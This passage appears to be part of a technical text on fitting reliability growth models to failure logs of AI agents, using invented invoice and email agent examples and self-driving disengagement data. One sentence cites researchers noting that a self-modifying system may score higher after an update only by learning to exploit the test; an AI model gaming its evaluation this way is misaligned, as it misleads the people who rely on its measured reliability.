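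The same idea works with rates per hour. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a model by Hong and colleagues in which disturbances of each type j arrive with intensity λⱼ, and each one causes a failure with probability pⱼ. The overall failure intensity is the sum of λⱼ × pⱼ. Stress tests can estimate pⱼ, but only records from real use can give λⱼ. The table uses invented figures for the original invoice agent, which had an MTBF of 50 hours.

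| Disturbance | Arrivals per task-hour (from logs) | Chance of a wrong payment (from tests) | Wrong payments per task-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup times out | 2 | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| Lookup returns an outdated record | 0.02 | 25% | 0.005 |
| Credit note | 0.1 | 8% | 0.008 |
| Ordinary invoice, nothing unusual | 20 | 0.025% | 0.005 |
| Total | | | 0.020 |

Credit notes cause the most wrong payments in service, even though outdated records look worst in the test. Improving how the agent handles credit notes would therefore help more than starting with outdated records. No stress test can speed up testing on the ordinary invoices in the last row, because nothing unusual happens to them. Showing that the agent gets fewer than 0.025% of them wrong takes about 12,000 invoices without an error.

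Some arrival rates are hard to measure. A reply containing an outdated record looks like any other reply, so the company would have to check a sample of replies against the accounting software's own records.

Reweighting also becomes imprecise when the test contains few tasks of a kind that is common in real use. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is now the weight of each test task, measures the loss of precision. If month-end corrections make up 2% of 1,000 test tasks but half of the real work, each of those 20 tasks gets a weight of 25 and every other task about 0.5. The effective sample size is then about 78, and a few unlucky results among the 20 tasks could change the estimate considerably.

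If a company searches for weak spots by grouping its tasks in many ways and reports the group with the worst result, part of that result is bad luck. Xu and colleagues therefore use one set of tasks to choose a reweighting rule and another to estimate its effect. The rule may use only features known before the run, such as the required tools or the length of the request. In one study, they compared three ways of organizing an agent on 80 customer-service tasks. On the first 40 tasks, adding a planner and a checker improved the success rate by 3.75 percentage points, or three runs out of 80, but on the other 40 the gain was zero.

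No weighting can represent a kind of task that the test doesn't contain. If the company compares its logs with the test set and finds that 3% of real invoices belong to no tested kind, it should report a range. The 2.4% error rate falls to 2.3% if the agent gets all the unfamiliar invoices right, and rises to 5.3% if it gets them all wrong.

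## Tracking improvement after fixes: reliability growth models

When a test or a log exposes a weakness in an agent, the team usually tries to fix it. If the fixes work, the failure intensity falls, which engineers call reliability growth. A reliability growth model is a curve that the team fits to its failure log. It estimates how reliable the system is after the fixes so far, and how much more reliable it would become with further testing and fixing.

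### The power law

Engineers call the routine behind these models "test, analyse and fix". They run the system until it fails, find the cause, change the system and resume the test. An ordinary MTBF is misleading here because it averages over versions of the system that no longer exist.

Suppose the company builds a second agent, which answers suppliers' emails about late payments. An answer with a wrong date or amount counts as a failure, and the team corrects the prompt or the tools after each one. The agent fails 20 times in its first 100 task-hours and 40 times in its first 400, so its MTBF over the whole test is 10 hours. But it fails only 20 times in the last 300 hours, or once every 15 hours, and it is probably more reliable at the end of that stretch than at the start.

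The power-law model assumes that the expected number of failures by exposure t is

N(t) = λt^β.

J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed this pattern in the 1960s in equipment under development. Larry Crow, at the US Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), later gave it a statistical form, often called the Crow-AMSAA model. The model assumes that engineers keep making fixes as failures occur, according to *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025), which uses it to estimate how many test miles self-driving cars need.

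The failure intensity is the slope of the curve, λβt^(β−1). If β is below 1 the system is improving, if it is 1 the intensity is constant, and if it is above 1 the system is getting worse. The formula has the same form as the Weibull hazard rate, but it gives the failure intensity of a repaired system.

For the email agent, failures doubled when exposure quadrupled, so 4^β = 2 and β = 0.5. Then λ = 20/√100 = 2. At 400 hours the intensity is 2 × 0.5/√400 = 0.05 failures per hour, so the current MTBF is 20 hours, twice the cumulative MTBF (the average over the test). In general, the current MTBF is the cumulative MTBF divided by β.

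The model also predicts how much testing the agent needs to reach a given MTBF. With these values, the current MTBF in hours equals the square root of the total task-hours, so the agent would reach the invoice agent's original MTBF of 50 hours after 2,500 task-hours. Doubling the MTBF takes four times as many total task-hours.

Two points are enough for a sketch, but a proper fit uses every failure time. If the test stops at exposure T after n failures at times tᵢ, the estimate is

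β = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ).

If this also gives a β of 0.5 for the email agent's 40 failures, the 95% interval for β is 0.36 to 0.67. The interval for the current MTBF is roughly 13 to 31 hours.

### Testing for a trend

Before fitting a curve, the team should check whether there is any trend to fit. The Laplace test compares the average failure time t̄ with the midpoint of the test:

U = (t̄ − T/2) / (T/√(12n)).

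If the intensity is constant, failures spread evenly and U behaves like a standard normal variable. A value below −1.96 suggests that reliability is improving, and a value above 1.96 suggests that it is declining. For the email agent, the average failure time should be about 133 hours, against a midpoint of 200, so U is about −3.7, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Weaker growth is much harder to detect. If β is 0.5, about 15 failures give an 80% chance of showing an improvement at the 5% significance level. If β is 0.8, meaning that four times the exposure brings three times the failures, the team needs about 160. Growth models therefore work best on systems that fail often. At one wrong payment in 50 task-hours, the invoice agent would take 8,000 task-hours to produce 160 failures, and few companies would leave its model unchanged for that long.

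### Models that count faults

Software engineers also built growth models from explicit assumptions about faults in a program. The Jelinski-Moranda model starts with N₀ faults, each of which causes failures at the same rate φ. After i − 1 repairs, the failure rate is

φ × (N₀ − i + 1).

The rate is constant between failures and drops by φ at each repair. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), a study of how to forecast outages in machine-learning services, lists what the model takes for granted:

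- Failures are independent, equally likely and equally severe.
- Programmers repair each fault instantly and add no new ones.
- The software operates in testing as it does in production.

The Goel-Okumoto model treats the number of faults as random, with mean a. If testing exposes each fault at rate b, the expected number of failures by exposure t is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

This curve levels off at a, so the model still assumes a limited stock of faults and successful repairs.

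The Musa-Okumoto model has no such limit. It assumes that each failure and its repair cut the intensity by a fixed percentage. The reasoning is that testing finds the most frequent faults first, so later repairs bring smaller gains. With starting intensity λ₀ and a rate of decline θ, the expected number of failures is

m(t) = (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θt).

It also assumes that repairs work and that the pattern of use stays the same. The table shows each model fitted to the email agent's failures, which totaled 20 by 100 hours and 40 by 400 hours.

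| Model | Failures it expects in total | Current MTBF at 400 hours | Failures expected in the next 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | No limit | 20 hours | 17 |
| Musa-Okumoto | No limit | 25 hours | 12 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 44 | 43 hours | 3 or 4 |

All three curves pass through the same two points, but their estimates of the current MTBF differ by a factor of two and their forecasts by a factor of almost five. A manager who assumes, as the Goel-Okumoto model does, that the agent has a limited number of faults would therefore release it much sooner.

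### Whether agents meet the assumptions

A fault in a program is a wrong piece of code, and correcting it stops the failures it caused. An agent's mistakes often can't be traced to a specific piece of code. If a new instruction lowers the invoice agent's error rate on credit notes from 8% to 3%, the team has reduced the agent's tendency to make those mistakes but hasn't eliminated it. Nobody can count how many such tendencies a language model has.

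Wu's eight-week record of a personal assistant suggests that new kinds of failure don't run out quickly. Silent failures kept appearing at a roughly constant rate as defences accumulated, each time in a new form. Wu concludes that silent failure is a class of bug rather than a finite list of bugs. However, Wu did not run a trend test, and the assistant's software kept changing during the study.

Some repairs in the same record also lasted. Failures that Wu turned into automatic checks of the whole codebase had not returned by the end of the study, while some that Wu corrected only once did return. For example, two days after Wu repaired a missing import statement in one script, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. So repairs can stop a known failure from recurring without lowering the rate at which unknown ones appear, and a growth model that counts both together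 can't show this.

Fixes can also cause new failures. In Wu's system, a helper meant to retry failed operations silently stopped twenty scripts partway through, which was worse than the problem it solved. Suppose each failure prompts a fix that removes the fault with probability p and adds an equally bad one with probability q. A system that starts with N₀ faults then fails N₀/(p − q) times on average before no faults remain. With 44 faults, perfect repairs would lead to 44 failures, but p = 0.8 and q = 0.3 would lead to 88. If q is as large as p, the system does not improve on average.

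How close a fix comes to the classical idea of a repair depends on what the team changes.

| Fix | What it affects | How it departs from a classical repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tool guard, such as a check of bank accounts against the supplier register | One kind of action | Hardly at all, as long as the guard works |
| Prompt edit | Potentially every task, because the model reads the whole prompt each time | It may make a mistake rarer without ending it, and may disturb other work |
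| Retraining | All of the model's weights | It may damage abilities that the old version had |
| New model | Everything except the harness and stored memory | The old failure log no longer describes the agent |

Pan and colleagues add that a system that retrains or modifies itself may score higher after an update only because it has learned to exploit the test.

Upgrades caused a similar problem in older computing systems. Shchurov (2015), in *Industrial Computing Systems*, separates updates that fix bugs, which lower the failure rate, from upgrades that add code, which raise it. A major new release puts the system back at the start of its early-failure period. Because vendors keep adding code, the software's failure rate settles above zero. Swapping an agent's model is at least as large a change as a major release, and the new model may also mishandle the old one's memory files.

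Every growth model also assumes that the work stays the same, so changes in the work can look like growth. The invoice agent's log had 6 wrong payments in 80 task-hours of month-end corrections and 2 in 320 hours of other work. If the company had tested the agent on all the month-end work first, the power law would give β = 0.18 and a current MTBF of 280 hours, although nobody had fixed anything. The agent's MTBF on ordinary work is only 160 hours.

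For the same reason, two companies with identical agents can see different rates of reliability growth. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that a language model's reliability depends on how people use it, as with other software. Fixes to how the agents handle credit notes, for example, do little for a company that rarely receives them.

### A model swap in the middle of the log

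Suppose the provider withdraws the email agent's model after 400 hours, and the company replaces it. The failure intensity doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 per hour and stays there. The agent fails 20 times in the next 200 hours, bringing the total to 60 failures in 600 hours.

Since the swap, the agent's MTBF has fallen to 10 hours. The cumulative MTBF is also 10 hours, the same as before the swap, so a chart of it shows a plateau. A power law fitted to all 60 failures gives β = 0.6 and a current MTBF of 16.7 hours. A report to management based on this fit would describe an agent that is still improving, with an MTBF a little below the earlier estimate of 20 hours.

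A trend test on the pooled log also gives the wrong answer. Laplace's U is −2.0, just inside the range that suggests improvement, because the many failures in the first 100 hours outweigh the recent increase. A test for an overall trend isn't designed to detect a fall followed by a jump.

Splitting the log at the swap shows that the new model failed 20 times in 200 hours, while the old curve predicted only 9 failures. The new model's MTBF is therefore 10 hours, with a 95% interval from 6.5 to 16. If the old curve's prediction were right, 20 or more failures would occur in about 1 in 1,000 such periods. The evidence isn't quite that strong, because the curve itself was uncertain. If the old MTBF was really 13 hours, at the bottom of its interval, about 14 failures would be expected and the chance of 20 or more would be 8%.

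The company could also keep one model for the whole log and let the intensity change at the swap:

λ(t) = λβt^(β−1) × exp(γz),

where z is 0 before the swap and 1 after it. Here exp(γ) would be about 2.2, because the new model failed 20 times where the old curve predicted 9. This is useful when much of the software stays the same and the team keeps fixing it. It assumes that the old growth curve still applies after the swap apart from a constant factor, which the team can check only with more data. Pan and colleagues recommend recording model version, tools and memory policy so that analysts can fit terms of this kind.

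### Uneven counts in the self-driving data

The closest real evidence on AI systems comes from self-driving cars. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) fitted growth models to the 479 disengagements that Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox reported in California over two years. It modelled each vehicle's failure intensity as a common curve multiplied by the miles the vehicle drove, so that a car didn't appear to improve just because it was driven less. It compared the Musa-Okumoto model with two models that level off and a flexible curve that assumes no particular formula.

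The disengagement rate fell at three of the companies. At Waymo it went from about 0.1 to 0.05 per thousand miles, and at Cruise from 0.2 to 0.05. Pony AI's fell from about 10 to 0.1, but the high starting figure depends on two cars that drove very little and had all of the company's disengagements in the first 200 days. Zoox stayed at about 0.6.

The data weren't sufficient to tell which growth model was right. Hong and colleagues compared models using a score on which lower is better. For Waymo, the best formula that levels off scored 2769.70, and Musa-Okumoto, which doesn't level off, scored 2769.78. The flexible curve did much better, at 2756, so Waymo's rate probably changed less regularly than any of the formulas allows. An interval for the parameter that determines where Waymo's curve levels off ran from 56 to 188. Since 224 disengagements weren't enough to show whether the curve levels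 off, or where, the few dozen failures in a typical agent's log won't be enough either.

Pan and colleagues reanalysed the data with a simpler method that a company could copy. They added up disengagements and miles by company and month, and estimated the percentage change in the rate per month. They also corrected for the clustering of disengagements. The ratio of observed to predicted scatter, introduced earlier with the Poisson process, is

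φ = Σ((y − μ)²/μ) / (number of months − number of fitted parameters),

where y is the count in a month and μ the count that the model predicts. They then multiplied each standard error by √φ. The intervals in the table follow from those standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | φ | Change in rate per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.03 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.09 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
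| Pony AI | 43 | 2.99 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 1.12 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved, but Waymo and Zoox did not clearly improve. Without the correction for clustering, Waymo's decline would have been nearly statistically significant. A φ of 2 means that its 224 disengagements carry about as much information as 110 independent ones. Both analyses estimate that Waymo's rate fell by roughly 40% or 50% over the two years, but Pan and colleagues add that a fall of this size could be chance. They would keep monitoring Waymo rather than report progress.

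Pony AI's result is probably less certain than its interval suggests, because much of the decline depends on two cars at the start. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that monthly totals hide differences between vehicles, and that the correction rescales the variance without explaining it.

The data also can't show that fixes caused the improvement, because the reports don't record which version of the software each car was running. Human drivers decide on many of the disengagements, so if they came to trust the cars and intervened less often, the rate would fall even if the software stayed the same. Similarly, if a clerk grew used to an invoice agent and checked fewer payments, the recorded failure rate would fall even if the agent hadn't improved. The log would miss these failures in addition to the silent ones that never reach it.

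Clustering matters just as much for an agent. Suppose the email agent's 20 failures after the model swap fell into eight 25-hour blocks as 0, 1, 7, 2, 0, 6, 1 and 3. The mean is 2.5 and φ is 2.9. Allowing for this clustering widens the interval for the MTBF from roughly 6.5–16 hours to 5–21 hours, which includes the old model's 20 hours. The company could no longer be confident that the swap made the agent less reliable.

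Before drawing any conclusion, the company should check whether the failures in the two bad blocks share a cause. If they do, it should repeat the analysis, counting causes instead of failures.

### Evidence on AI systems other than cars

Pan and colleagues describe an experiment by Faddi and colleagues (2025) that used retraining as the repair. Faddi's team trained a neural network to recognize objects in small photographs, then attacked it by slightly changing the pixels to cause misclassification. They counted each misclassified image as a failure. As the network trained on the attacked images, they fitted growth models that included the strength and mix of the attacks and the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step.

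These extra variables helped the models track the number of failures. This is evidence that a growth model can follow repairs made by retraining, if it also accounts for how hard the test was at each stage. But accuracy sometimes fell before it recovered, which violates the assumption that every repair helps. The network also had no tools, memory or long tasks, and every photograph had a known right answer, while an agent's work often has none.

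Nobody seems to have published a growth model fitted to a language-model agent's own failure log. *DarwinNet* (2026), a proposal for computer networks in which a language model writes new communication rules after a mismatch, uses a Crow-AMSAA model with β = 0.6. The simulation's designers chose that value, so the steady improvement in the resulting chart is an assumption. The paper calls the chart a formal verification of predictable reliability growth, but it would be evidence only if the mismatches had come from a running network.

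*Measuring the Unmeasurable* shows that if an agent moves between states with fixed probabilities and rarely fails, the count of failures approaches the kind of Poisson process that growth models use. This helps to justify modeling failure counts this way, but it doesn't show that an agent has a limited number of faults or that fixes work. The paper also rates the classical models as only an indirect fit for agents, because they use total counts rather than what happened inside each run.

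The main obstacle is a lack of data. Pan and colleagues know of no field repository of agents' failures and exposure, and they think engineers could apply the existing models to agents once such records exist. The formulas may carry over, but even with that data, prompt edits would still behave differently from code repairs.

### Improvement across model releases

Reliability growth in one deployed agent is different from the improvement a company might expect from each new model. A growth curve follows one system as the team removes its faults, while a series of model releases is more like a series of car models. The 2026 car may be more reliable than the 2024 car, but releasing it doesn't repair any 2024 cars, and the new design may have defects that the old one didn't.

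Rabanser and colleagues measured how reliability changed over 24 months of releases. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to mid-2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing and work with files, and the 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench that remained after other researchers found errors in the rest. Each model attempted every task five times, and also faced reworded instructions, tool faults and changed data formats.

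Their overall score averages three qualities:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy a model keeps when instructions, tools or formats change.
- Predictability is whether the model's stated confidence matches its results.

Accuracy rose steadily, but the reliability score rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but their results were not much more consistent from run to run. They also broke fewer rules, which Rabanser and colleagues scored separately. Most models coped well with tool faults, but some still lost accuracy when the instructions were reworded.

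This doesn't mean that the failure rate stayed the same. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, and so a model can fail much less often without scoring higher. Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A model that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the others gets a perfect 1. A model that solves every task 90% of the time gets 0.64, although it fails a quarter as often. The first may be easier to manage, because a company can learn which tasks to keep away from it. But a company that counts wrong payments would prefer the second.

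They accept that their scores differ from the classical probability of working without failure. They think nobody has yet defined an agent's failures, mix of tasks and operating conditions precisely enough to apply the classical definition. They used one harness per benchmark and had a language model judge rule-breaking. Their results are good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't automatically bring consistency, but they can't be used to predict the failure intensity of a company's agent after an upgrade, because the scores don't include exposure and the tasks aren't the company's own.

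### From a failure log to a forecast

These steps turn a failure log into a growth estimate that the company can check.

1. **Log exposure and version with every failure.** Each entry needs the task-hours so far, the kind of task, the cause, and the versions of the model, prompt, tools and memory. The log also needs the date and purpose of each fix, including fixes that the team later withdrew. It should also record faults that the agent corrected itself, since a trend in those shows up much sooner.

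2. **Divide the log into phases and test each for a trend.** Strictly, every fix creates a new configuration, so a growth curve always covers several. A phase is a stretch in which the model, the memory system and the mix of work stay the same and the only changes are small fixes, such as prompt edits and tool guards. A new model or a round of retraining starts another phase. Within each phase, the team calculates Laplace's U and divides it by √φ if the failures cluster. If U is between −1.96 and 1.96, it reports a plain MTBF with its interval. A trend in a phase without any fixes has another cause, such as an ageing memory or a change in the work.

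3. **Fit more than one model to the current phase.** The power law and Goel-Okumoto models make a useful pair, because one has no limit on the number of failures and the other does. If their estimates of the current MTBF differ as much as 20 and 43 hours, the team should report both. When a new phase starts, exposure counts from zero again, although the team can carry over the list of known causes and retest each one on the new model.

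4. **Write down a forecast and compare it with later failures.** At 400 hours, the email agent's team has forecasts of 17, 12 and 3 or 4 failures for the next 400 hours, on the condition that it keeps testing and fixing as before. If 12 occur, the Goel-Okumoto model is almost certainly wrong for this agent, but the other two remain plausible. A model that forecasts badly within its own phase shouldn't decide when to release the agent. If no model forecasts well, the team can freeze the agent and measure its MTBF directly, which at 20 hours per failure takes about 400 task-hours to produce 20 failures.
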